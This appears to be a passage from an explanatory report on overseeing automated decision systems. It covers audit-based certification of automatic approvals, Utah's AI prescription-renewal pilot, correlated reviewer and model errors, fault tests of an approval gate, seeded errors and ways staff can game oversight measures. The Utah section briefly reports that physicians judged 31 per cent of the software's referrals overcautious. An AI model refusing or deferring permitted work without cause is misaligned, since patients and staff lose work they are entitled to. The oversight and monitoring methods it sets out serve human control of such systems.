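Suppose the director has set a limit of 1.5 per cent for wrong approvals. The office audits 100 approvals a month, waits two months for each result and pools three months of results, so the average result is three months old. The director assumes the error rate could rise by up to 0.1 percentage points a month. Over three months, that adds up to 0.3 points and raises the bound from 1.0 per cent to 1.3 per cent. This is still within the limit, so the system may continue to approve applications.

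Pooling more months gives a larger sample but older evidence. The next table assumes that no audit finds an error.

| Months pooled | Audits | Average age in months | Bound from audits | Allowance for age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 3 | 0.99% | 0.30 | 1.29% |
| 8 | 800 | 5.5 | 0.37% | 0.55 | 0.92% |
| 24 | 2,400 | 13.5 | 0.12% | 1.35 | 1.47% |

Eight months would be the best of these choices. The office could also keep automatic approval after one error, with a total of 1.27 per cent, whereas one error in the three-month sample would raise the total to 2.2 per cent. But the office has to choose the period before it sees the errors, or it could pick whichever period looked best.

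### Approve, review or block

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) uses this calculation to decide which financial transactions a system may handle alone. A model gives each transaction a fraud score from 0 to 1. The system approves transactions with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to an analyst. Approving a fraud and blocking an honest customer are different errors, so each has its own limit.

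The model's scores only rank the transactions. Whether the system may act on them depends on audits, in seven steps that Deng repeats in each period:

1. Choose transactions to audit at random, each with the same known chance.
2. Use only the audit results that have already arrived.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the audits and errors and work out the average age of the results, over a stretch of time chosen beforehand.
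4. Add the Kullback-Leibler bound to the allowance for age, and certify the threshold only if the total is within the limit.
5. Use the highest certified threshold for approvals and the lowest for blocking. If no threshold passes, switch off that automatic action.
6. If the two regions overlap, keep automatic approval and switch off automatic blocking.
7. Send every other transaction to an analyst, and count audits of automated transactions as part of the analysts' workload.

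Trimming the blocking region in step 6 would seem less drastic, but it would create a smaller region that nobody had tested.

In one example, audits of online payments with scores up to 0.0373 had found 85 frauds in 6,643 cases (1.28 per cent). The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906 per cent, just below the limit of 2 per cent, so the system could approve such payments. That day it approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments and left 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. Of the 2,777 approved payments, 41 (1.48 per cent) later proved fraudulent.

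The margin in this example was thin. The evidence was 15 days old on average, and Deng had set the allowance for age to zero. An allowance of 0.007 percentage points a day would have ruled out this threshold.

When many thresholds are tested repeatedly, one may pass by luck, so Deng divides a total error chance of 5 per cent among all the thresholds and periods. With 40 thresholds for each action, the minimum number of clean audits for a 1 per cent limit rises from 299 to 784 in the first period and 1,279 in the twelfth.

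### Why past audits can't certify today's risk

Deng proves that audits alone can't guarantee today's error rate. A housing office could have the same past audits and receive the same applications today, with the same scores, in two different worlds. In one, all of today's automatic approvals are right, and in the other they are all wrong because a forger began selling perfect payslips last night. The office can't tell which world it is in, so any rule it uses gives the same answer in both, and a rule that certifies today's approvals as safe is wrong in the second.

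Watching for unusual scores does not solve this, because the scores are identical in both cases. The office has to assume some limit on how fast the error rate can change.

Under such an assumption, Deng proves that the method has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever certifying a region whose current risk is above its limit. This bound covers every threshold, both actions and all periods together. The proof requires that the audits are random, that nobody chooses the thresholds or the period of evidence by looking at the audit errors, and that the average risk rises no faster than the allowance permits.

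If the allowance is too small, the guarantee weakens by the shortfall multiplied by the age of the evidence. Suppose the housing office allows 0.1 points a month but the true rise is 0.3. With evidence three months old, the error rate could then be 0.6 points above the limit. In Deng's simulations of systems slightly over the limit, the highest rate of wrongful authorisation was 4 per cent with the correct allowance, 61 per cent with half of it and almost 100 per cent with none. An allowance 50 per cent too large nearly eliminated these mistakes but cut the average chance of authorising a safe system from 29.5 to 1.2 per cent.

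Historical data may not provide the right figure for the allowance. Deng tried to estimate possible increases from the earlier part of each dataset, but there were so few audits that the typical upper bound on the increase was 8 to 16 times the entire risk limit. The allowance is therefore largely a judgement, and the person who makes it should sign it.

### Results on three datasets

Deng tested the method on three public datasets with known outcomes, simulating both the random audits and the delay before their results arrived. No company used it on live transactions. The figures below are averages over ten simulated selections of audits, with the allowance for age set to zero.

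| Dataset | Audit rate | Limit on approved fraud | Share automated | Total review workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 10% | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| Card transactions (ULB-Worldline) | 20% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++) | 30% | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100 per cent because people also audit some automated transactions. For Bitcoin, those audits made up more than half of the workload.

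The average fraud rate among approved transactions stayed within the limit on all three datasets. But the method allowed automatic blocking only for Bitcoin, so most automated decisions were approvals. For card transactions, the share automated ranged from about 33 to 96 per cent depending only on which transactions the simulation happened to audit.

The results also depend heavily on the scoring model and on the assumption that risk does not change. When Deng allowed for risk to change by 0.05 percentage points a day, the share of online payments automated fell from 84.4 to 5.4 per cent. When Deng assumed no change in risk but used a simpler scoring model, the share fell to 35.6 per cent.

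A simpler method, which also used only audit results that had arrived, needed less review than Deng's on all three datasets. Deng attributes the difference to accounting for old evidence, but the allowance for old evidence was zero in this comparison, so that can't be the direct reason. The two methods' different statistical bounds are a more likely explanation. The reason to use Deng's method is that it can include a stated allowance for old evidence and refuse to automate when the evidence is too old.

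### Why more auditing first frees reviewers and later burdens them

An audit costs reviewers time today but may let the system handle more cases later. If *a* is the share of cases that the system decides and *q* is the share of those that people audit, the total workload is:

(1 − *a*) + *q* × *a*

Suppose the housing office audits only 25 approvals a month. Even if it never finds an error, the sum of its bound and allowance can't fall below about 1.7 per cent, because the evidence is old by the time the sample is large enough. If the limit is 1.5 per cent, reviewers would have to decide all 6,000 applications. With 100 audits a month, the office can justify automatic approval and replace the 6,000 reviews with those audits. Auditing 1,000 a month would mean checking 900 more cases to get stronger evidence than the office needs.

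Deng found this pattern with online payments. Audit rates of 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent led to total workloads of 27.0, 23.2, 29.5 and 37.6 per cent. These figures may describe the simpler method, since the 23.2 per cent matches its result in the main comparison. The reason for the pattern would be the same for both methods.

Audits are less useful when their results arrive late. For card transactions with a 10 per cent audit rate, the method could authorise some automation in 25.4 per cent of periods when results arrived immediately, but in only 2.9 per cent when they took seven hours. An office may therefore gain more by getting employers to reply sooner than by hiring another auditor.

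### Controlling errors over the long run

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, avoid an assumption about change by instead limiting the share of all the system's errors that escape an audit over a long series of decisions. Their basic method audits every case below a confidence threshold and spot-checks the rest at random.

An error found in a spot check counts for more than one found below the threshold, because it also represents errors that nobody saw. With a spot-check rate of 5 per cent, it represents about 20 errors. If the target is to let at most 10 per cent of errors escape, one error found in a spot check raises the threshold 170 times as far as an error found below the threshold lowers it. The method therefore responds strongly when spot checks find errors that the model made with high confidence.

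This works whatever the data look like, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. But the guarantee applies to an average over the whole series, so it does not contradict Deng's proof. The forger's payslips could still get through today, and the method would respond only after spot checks had found some of them. The method is also slow when errors are rare. With a 5 per cent spot-check rate and a typical step size (0.05), the share that escapes could be 10 percentage points from the target after 400 errors and 1 point after 4,000. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor is always right.

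The housing office could use this method to direct its daily audits, but the director still needs a limit on current risk and an assumption about change to decide whether the system should have any authority this month.

### Prescriptions in Utah

In a pilot that began in January 2026, Utah is letting software from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, with less physician review in each phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. In the first, a physician reviews every renewal for 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the review takes place after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy. In the third, physicians check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The Utah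 Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) specifies that these renewals are chosen at random, and that the system must show consistent safety in each phase before it moves to the next.

The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. If each patient counts as one case and the first 250 reviews found no serious errors, the error rate could still be 1.2 per cent. After 1,250 reviews without a serious error, it could still be 0.24 per cent, or about one patient in 420. That rate might be acceptable for delayed allergy tablets but not for dangerous doses of a blood thinner, and the permitted drugs include both kinds.

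After five months, physicians had agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the software proposed, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The physicians knew what the software had recommended and judged each renewal on information the software had gathered, so their agreement isn't equivalent to a diagnostic audit. The software had also passed 28 per cent of requests to a physician without recommending a renewal, and physicians considered 31 per cent of those referrals overcautious.

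### Who should set the limit?

Statistics can show whether an error rate is likely to be below 1.5 per cent, but not whether that rate is acceptable. In the housing office, a limit of 1.5 per cent permits up to 90 wrong approvals a month. At €200 each, these would cost €18,000, compared with €60,000 for reviewing all 6,000 applications at €10 each. Neither the operations manager, whose backlog shrinks if the limit is loose, nor the company that sells the model should set the limit. The director should sign it after hearing from caseworkers and people who represent tenants, and before anyone sees the audit results.

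Whoever sets the limit also has to state what it measures. In Deng's card transactions, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved transactions. A housing office that only counts wrong decisions could similarly miss that a few of them were very expensive.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter complaining that nobody had consulted the board and recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and it replied that other medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch.

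Later pilots involve the board more. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health, whose software prescribes acne creams, met the board before approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Two other companies need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight. Requiring approval is a better safeguard than a count of patients, because somebody has to look at the evidence and take responsibility for the decision.

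### When should authority end?

The system's authority to act without review depends on evidence that its error rate is within the limit. That authority should lapse when the evidence is no longer good enough, and the director should not wait for proof that the system is unsafe. If the housing office stops auditing, its total of 1.3 per cent rises by 0.1 points a month and passes the 1.5 per cent limit after two months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

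A change to the model, the application form or the law calls for an immediate pause, because the old audits covered a different system or different rules. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget also reports, warns that once an organisation has adopted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the same scrutiny. A serious fault also justifies a pause, even before it shows up in the error statistics. If one audit reveals that the software counts blank pages as payslips, the office knows that other applications have the same problem.

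A standard warning level for all systems would not work. On a fourth dataset of synthetic account applications, 99.2 per cent remained automated despite a large allowance for change, 10 per cent of the risk limit in each period. Deng had expected this allowance to stop all automation, but the recent evidence left a wide margin below the limit. The office has to calculate the margin for each type of case.

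A system's authority to act without review can be reduced instead of withdrawn. Utah kept the Doctronic pilot but removed two drugs from its list, and the housing office could raise its approval cut-off from 90 to 95 if it had chosen that alternative in advance and its audits supported it. The Utah agreement allows the state to end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but this protects patients only if they can get their renewals elsewhere. If the housing office withdrew automatic approval altogether, staff would need 1,000 hours a month to review 6,000 applications at ten minutes each. Unless the director has arranged for those staff hours in advance, the office will be under pressure to keep the system running whatever the audits find.

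## How can an organisation test whether the three controls work together?

Audits of automatic approvals cover only one of the ways a wrong decision can reach a housing applicant. To count all the wrong decisions applicants receive, the director also has to follow cases through abstention and review.

### From 570 errors to 320

With no controls, the model gets 570 of the same 10,000 past applications wrong. With the threshold at 0.95, it decides 7,000 of them and gets 70 of those wrong. For simplicity, this assumes that every assessment above the threshold takes effect, although reviewers would actually check any refusals among them.

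The other 3,000 go to caseworkers. Suppose the office shows them the model's provisional assessment, which is wrong in 500 cases. They catch 60 per cent of the wrong assessments and wrongly overturn 2 per cent of the 2,500 right ones.

| Source of the error | If caseworkers catch 60% | If they catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The model's automatic decisions | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong assessments that caseworkers accept | 200 | 350 |
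| Right assessments that they overturn | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 320 | 470 |

At the higher catch rate, 250 of the 320 uncaught errors get past human review, although caseworkers review less than a third of the cases. Raising the threshold would make this worse. At 0.99, caseworkers might receive another 3,000 applications containing only ten errors. They would catch six of these and overturn about 60 correct assessments.

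Each percentage point added to the wrongful overturn rate creates 25 errors, whereas each point added to the catch rate removes only five. If a campaign to make reviewers more vigilant raised the catch rate from 60 to 80 per cent and wrongful overturns from 2 to 6 per cent, the total number of errors would not change.

The office could also hide the provisional assessment, as proper abstention requires. If unaided caseworkers err on 4 per cent of the declined cases, they make 120 errors and the total falls to 190. If they err on 12 per cent, the total rises to 430. Hiding the assessment reduces total errors only if unaided caseworkers err on fewer than 8.3 per cent of the declined cases, so the office has to measure that rate.

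The log changes none of these totals, since it only helps staff to trace errors afterwards.

### Why the failure rates don't multiply

Multiplying the model's error rate by the caseworkers' probably underestimates how many applications end in error. If the rates are 5.7 and 4 per cent, the result is 23 errors in 10,000 applications, but nobody reviews the 7,000 automatic decisions. On the other 3,000, the model and the caseworker read the same documents, so both will probably miss a second job that an applicant leaves out.

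*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models this with a method from reliability engineering, where one fault can disable two safety devices at once. Let *γ* be the chance that a shared cause makes both readers fail, and *q* the chance that each fails separately when there is no shared cause:

chance that both fail = *γ* + (1 − *γ*) × *q*²

Suppose the model and the caseworker each get 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. If their errors have no shared causes, both would be wrong on about ten of the same applications. If a shared cause makes both wrong on 30 applications, they would overlap on about five more by chance, for a total of about 35. If all their errors have shared causes, both are wrong on the same 100, and the caseworker catches none of the model's errors. According to the paper, even reviewers with nothing in common may miss the same hard cases.

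Some designs depend on errors being independent. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for labelling historical documents that accepts any answer on which two models agree and sends disagreements to people. It pairs different kinds of model to keep their errors separate, and it benefits because two models that are both wrong will often give different answers. A housing decision has only two possible outcomes, so two wrong answers always agree.

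Using a second model as the reviewer may not help much. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes.

Engineers who study human error already allow for dependence between people, where one person's failure makes another's more likely. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes a standard method with five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. At the "high" level, someone who would normally fail 4 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance of failing after a colleague has failed.

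The housing office can measure how often the model and its caseworkers make the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a paired-error audit for hospitals, in which a clinician and a model assess the same cases and an auditor compares both with the right answers. Suppose the office does this with 400 applications, and the model and the caseworkers each get 40 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four applications. If both are wrong on 22, the office should look for information missing from those files. Another reader of the same payslips would probably miss it too, but the employer's pay records might reveal it.

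### Fault tests

The office can test the gate by trying to get a decision past it. It should do this in a copy of the system, with invented applicants and a printer that sends nothing. Each test also checks the log, which must record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

| Test | What should happen | What the log should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a refusal letter without an approval | No letter | The blocked request |
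| Use the approval of a reviewer whose authority ended yesterday | No letter | The reviewer's identity and the expired authority |
| Upload a new payslip after the approval | The case returns to the queue | Both versions of the file |
| Switch off the check for missing evidence | Cases stay pending | When the check stopped and which cases it affected |
| Request the same approved letter twice | One letter | Both requests |
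| Disconnect the log | No letters or payments | Every held request, once the connection returns |

Testers should disable components one at a time, because the practitioner's two failed gates both let actions through when a component was missing. They should repeat the tests after every software update, including updates to programs that seem unrelated to the gate.

### Seeded errors at airports

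To measure whether reviewers notice mistakes, which fault tests don't show, an office can plant errors in the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch.

Airports have long done this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the software added it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. It compared scores on the projected images with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

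Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more real ones. A projected-threat score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of passing a covert test by almost half. But screeners caught only 79 per cent of items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projected images. Seeded errors therefore seem better for showing who is improving than for measuring the true catch rate.

One reason is that some projected threats look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search images from an airport. In almost one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag, which made it easier to spot. They estimated that without these flaws the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7, so artificial images make screeners'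 detection look only slightly better than it is.

Screeners may also learn to recognise particular images. The average score at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. Reviewers in a housing office would have the same advantage if the office kept testing them with the same forged payslip.

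### Seeded errors in a hospital

People search differently when they know they are in a test. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case, and they missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers.

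Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one test session and missed 12 per cent of the same cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital had missed in normal work. The session differed from normal work in other ways too, but a hospital that relied on it would have estimated its catch rate at 88 per cent, when the rate in normal work was 70 per cent.

An office should therefore add seeded errors slowly enough that mistakes stay about as common as usual. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes that in Wolfe and colleagues' search experiment, the miss rate fell from 30 to 16 per cent when targets appeared in 10 per cent of images instead of 1 per cent. One in six provisional assessments is wrong among the housing office's 3,000 declined cases, so 90 seeded errors a month would barely change the error rate. Only one in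 100 is wrong among a sample of automatic approvals, so even a few seeded errors would make mistakes much more common.

Adding many targets to keep people alert may only make them more suspicious. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), volunteers searched images for simulated tumours. The study compared having two people search each image with having one person search after the researchers had added so many extra targets that 44 per cent of images contained one. In the more realistic of two experiments, the extra targets increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing improvement in telling tumours from harmless shapes. The volunteers weren't radiologists, but the result is a good reason for an office that measures how many errors its reviewers catch to also measure how many correct outputs they overturn.

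### Choosing and placing the seeds

People who write seeded errors tend to choose ones that are easy to create, such as a wrong number. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. Human reviewers may miss different errors, but an office's test should include files with a missing payslip as well as files with a wrong total.

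The office also needs enough seeds. At the airport in Buser's study, each screener had to see about 100 projected images before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last six months the number had risen to 189, because most screeners were scoring near the top. If four housing caseworkers each handled 750 declined cases a month and 3 per cent were seeds, each caseworker would need more than four months to see 100 seeds. The team would see 90 a month, enough to measure a 60 per cent catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. Monthly results can therefore guide decisions about the process but not about individual staff.

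An organisation that plants test errors only in the reviewers' queue can't measure how many errors never reach it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across all the work of AI agents and counting those that neither the automated monitors nor the people catch. In the housing office example, caseworkers catch 60 per cent of the wrong assessments they see, but only 53 per cent of all wrong assessments (300 of 570). To measure this overall rate, the office would submit invented applications at the start of the process, in the same mix as real ones.

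Invented applicants must not receive real money. The log should mark seeded cases in a field that reviewers can't see, and the program that sends letters and payments should skip them. Staff should know that the office uses seeded cases, but not which ones they are.

### Testing abstention and the log

To test abstention, the office can take 200 complete files with known outcomes and make a second version of each with a necessary document missing. The model should decline the incomplete versions and assess most of the complete ones. Some of the incomplete versions should hide the gap, for example with a blank page or a payslip in someone else's name. The test should also include complete but unfamiliar files, such as an application from a sailor whose employer pays in two currencies.

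The test has to follow each case the model declines until it reaches a caseworker. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. A model can abstain correctly while a software fault sends the case to an unused queue. The office should also double the number of declined cases for a day in the test copy, to check that none lapse or go out unreviewed when the queue is full.

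Someone who did not build the log should test it. The office can choose 30 decisions at random and ask an outsider to work out, using only the log and the documents it refers to, what the model received, which rules applied, what the reviewer saw and who decided. The set should include seeded cases, because the office knows exactly what happened in those and can check the answers.

The outsider should then work in the other direction, taking 30 letters from the print room and 30 payments from the bank and looking for the matching log entries. A letter without a log entry is a serious finding even if the decision was right.

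### Silent deployment and staged release

In silent deployment, the system assesses live cases and records its answers, but nobody sees or acts on them. Poursoltan and colleagues describe how hospitals use this to check accuracy on their own patients, compare groups and estimate how many alerts staff would receive. The housing office could use a month of silent deployment to count the applications the model would decline, before hiring anyone to handle them.

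The caseworkers' decisions alone are not enough to judge the model's answers against. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and people extracted hospital quality measures from records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements. Someone therefore has to settle each disagreement between the model and a caseworker independently. Silent deployment also can't show what happens when caseworkers see the model's answers, because the answers are hidden from them.

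The next test is a staged release. The office could show the answers to caseworkers in one district, then allow automatic approvals there for the simplest claims, and extend the system only if the results meet limits the director set beforehand. Randomly choosing which districts start first makes the comparison fairer, because otherwise a good result may come from an easy district or a quiet month.

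Each stage needs a rule for going back. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose three alert levels for hospitals, at which staff investigate, recalibrate or return to the previous version. One of their triggers is the population stability index, which compares the current mix of cases with an earlier one. The index is the sum of (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a* / *b*) over all groups, where *a* is a group's current share of cases and *b* is its earlier share. They suggest investigating above 0.1 and retraining above 0.2, and say that each institution must adjust these limits.

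If the share of self-employed applicants rose from 20 to 30 per cent, the index would be only 0.05, even though the model is wrong about almost one in ten of the self-employed applicants it assesses. A new rent limit might not change the index at all, because the applicants could be the same as before.

### Periodic unassisted review

Reviewers who always see the model's answer may gradually lose the ability to judge a file without it. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, propose that hospitals periodically have reviewers assess matched cases with and without AI. The hospital would compare how many problems they find, how many false alarms they raise, how long they take and how often they agree. A lasting decline in unassisted performance would lead to more training, a redesigned process or less automation. Smith and Judeh have not tested the proposal,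 and they intend it to monitor the process, not to rate individual staff.

The housing office should draw the matched files from cases the model declined, so that this review also measures caseworkers' unaided error rate on those cases. That rate determines whether to show caseworkers the provisional assessment.

### Measures and how people can game them

| Measure | How people can game it | How the office can check |
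|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers overturn a few harmless cases each week | Compare it with the model's audited error rate |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | Managers choose easy seeds, or reviewers warn one another | Replace the seeds often and count wrongful overturns |
| Selective risk | The supplier raises the threshold until only easy cases remain | Report coverage beside it |
| Review time | Reviewers leave files open while doing something else | Record which documents they opened |
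| Number of cases waiting | Managers let applications lapse | Count lapsed applications as refusals |
| Completeness of the log | Staff paste the same reason into every entry | Have an outsider reconstruct a sample |

Measures are more useful together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing it. In the housing office, where 500 of 3,000 provisional assessments are wrong, an override rate of 1 per cent would mean 30 overrides. Even if all 30 were right, caseworkers would have caught only 6 per cent of the errors.

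### A simulation of food-assistance payments

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a similar process for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6 per cent or more. This rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. States can lower it by having an experienced reviewer check cases before they pay benefits.

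The simulation compared three ways of directing that review. A statistical model can rank cases by risk, an AI system can flag specific discrepancies for reviewers to check, or the two can work together. In the combined version, reviewers check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

Chohlas-Wood used federal records of real payment errors from 2024, but no AI system read any case files. The simulation instead assumed that:

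- AI flags 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file, and 80 per cent of its flags are right
- AI can't detect income that the household never reported
- a reviewer takes five minutes to check a flag and corrects 80 per cent of the real errors flagged
- an ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and has a 50 per cent chance of correcting the errors there

Under these assumptions, the combined approach brought 26 of 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) below 6 per cent. Risk scores alone brought 25 below that level, but at a median of about seven times the review cost. AI flags alone brought 19 below it. Chohlas-Wood then changed one assumption at a time.

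| Assumption | Jurisdictions below 6% with AI flags alone | With flags and risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of visible errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI can detect fewer types of error | 14 | 25 |
| AI can detect more types of error | 27 | 27 |

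With AI flags alone, the types of error the system could detect mattered more than how reliably it detected them. Even a perfect detector of visible errors couldn't detect that an applicant had left out a job.

Poor human correction harmed the combined approach slightly more than missed flags did. If the AI missed an error and the case had no other flags, a reviewer might still find the error in an ordinary check, but in flagged cases reviewers checked only the flag. An alternative procedure that also let them search the unflagged parts of these cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6 per cent but usually cost more. The housing office could face the same choice, because a flag about rent may draw attention away from a mistake about income.

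These results can't establish how a real programme would perform. The simulation treats AI detection and human correction as independent. Under the main assumptions, the AI flags 80 per cent of visible errors and reviewers correct 80 per cent of those, so 64 per cent are both flagged and corrected. In practice, an error that is hard for the AI to detect may also be hard for a reviewer to confirm, and reviewers who see many false flags may start dismissing true ones. The simulation also omits fatigue, so reviewers' success rate doesn't depend on how many flags they have already checked.

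Some other choices make the results look more favourable. The public records exclude ineligible households, which lowers the starting error rates in most states. For risk-based and combined review, the simulation used the set of checks that performed best in hindsight. The costs exclude developing the AI system and correcting the errors, and the simulation did not measure delays or extra document requests. Chohlas-Wood says it is still unclear whether AI can identify these errors reliably enough, and recommends comparing its flags with human assessments before running pilots.

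The study can help an organisation decide what a pilot should measure first. A state could replace the study's assumptions with its own figures by measuring which types of error its AI can find and how often reviewers correct them.

### How much field evidence is there?

There is very little field evidence on all three controls together. *Beyond accuracy* did not observe reviewers' decisions, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* did not measure shared errors in a working clinic, and Chohlas-Wood's simulation included neither a model that abstains nor an audit log. The Los Angeles court study tested assisted review with law students, and Deng tested automatic authority on past transactions. None of these studies followed live cases through abstention, review and logging and then counted the resulting wrong decisions.

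The housing office could run such a study itself. For a few months, it could randomly assign declined applications either to caseworkers who see the provisional assessment or to caseworkers who don't, then have auditors check a random sample of final decisions from each group. If the true error rates were 8.3 and 4 per cent, about 500 audits in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The auditors should not know which group a case came from, and the log would have to record what each caseworker saw.
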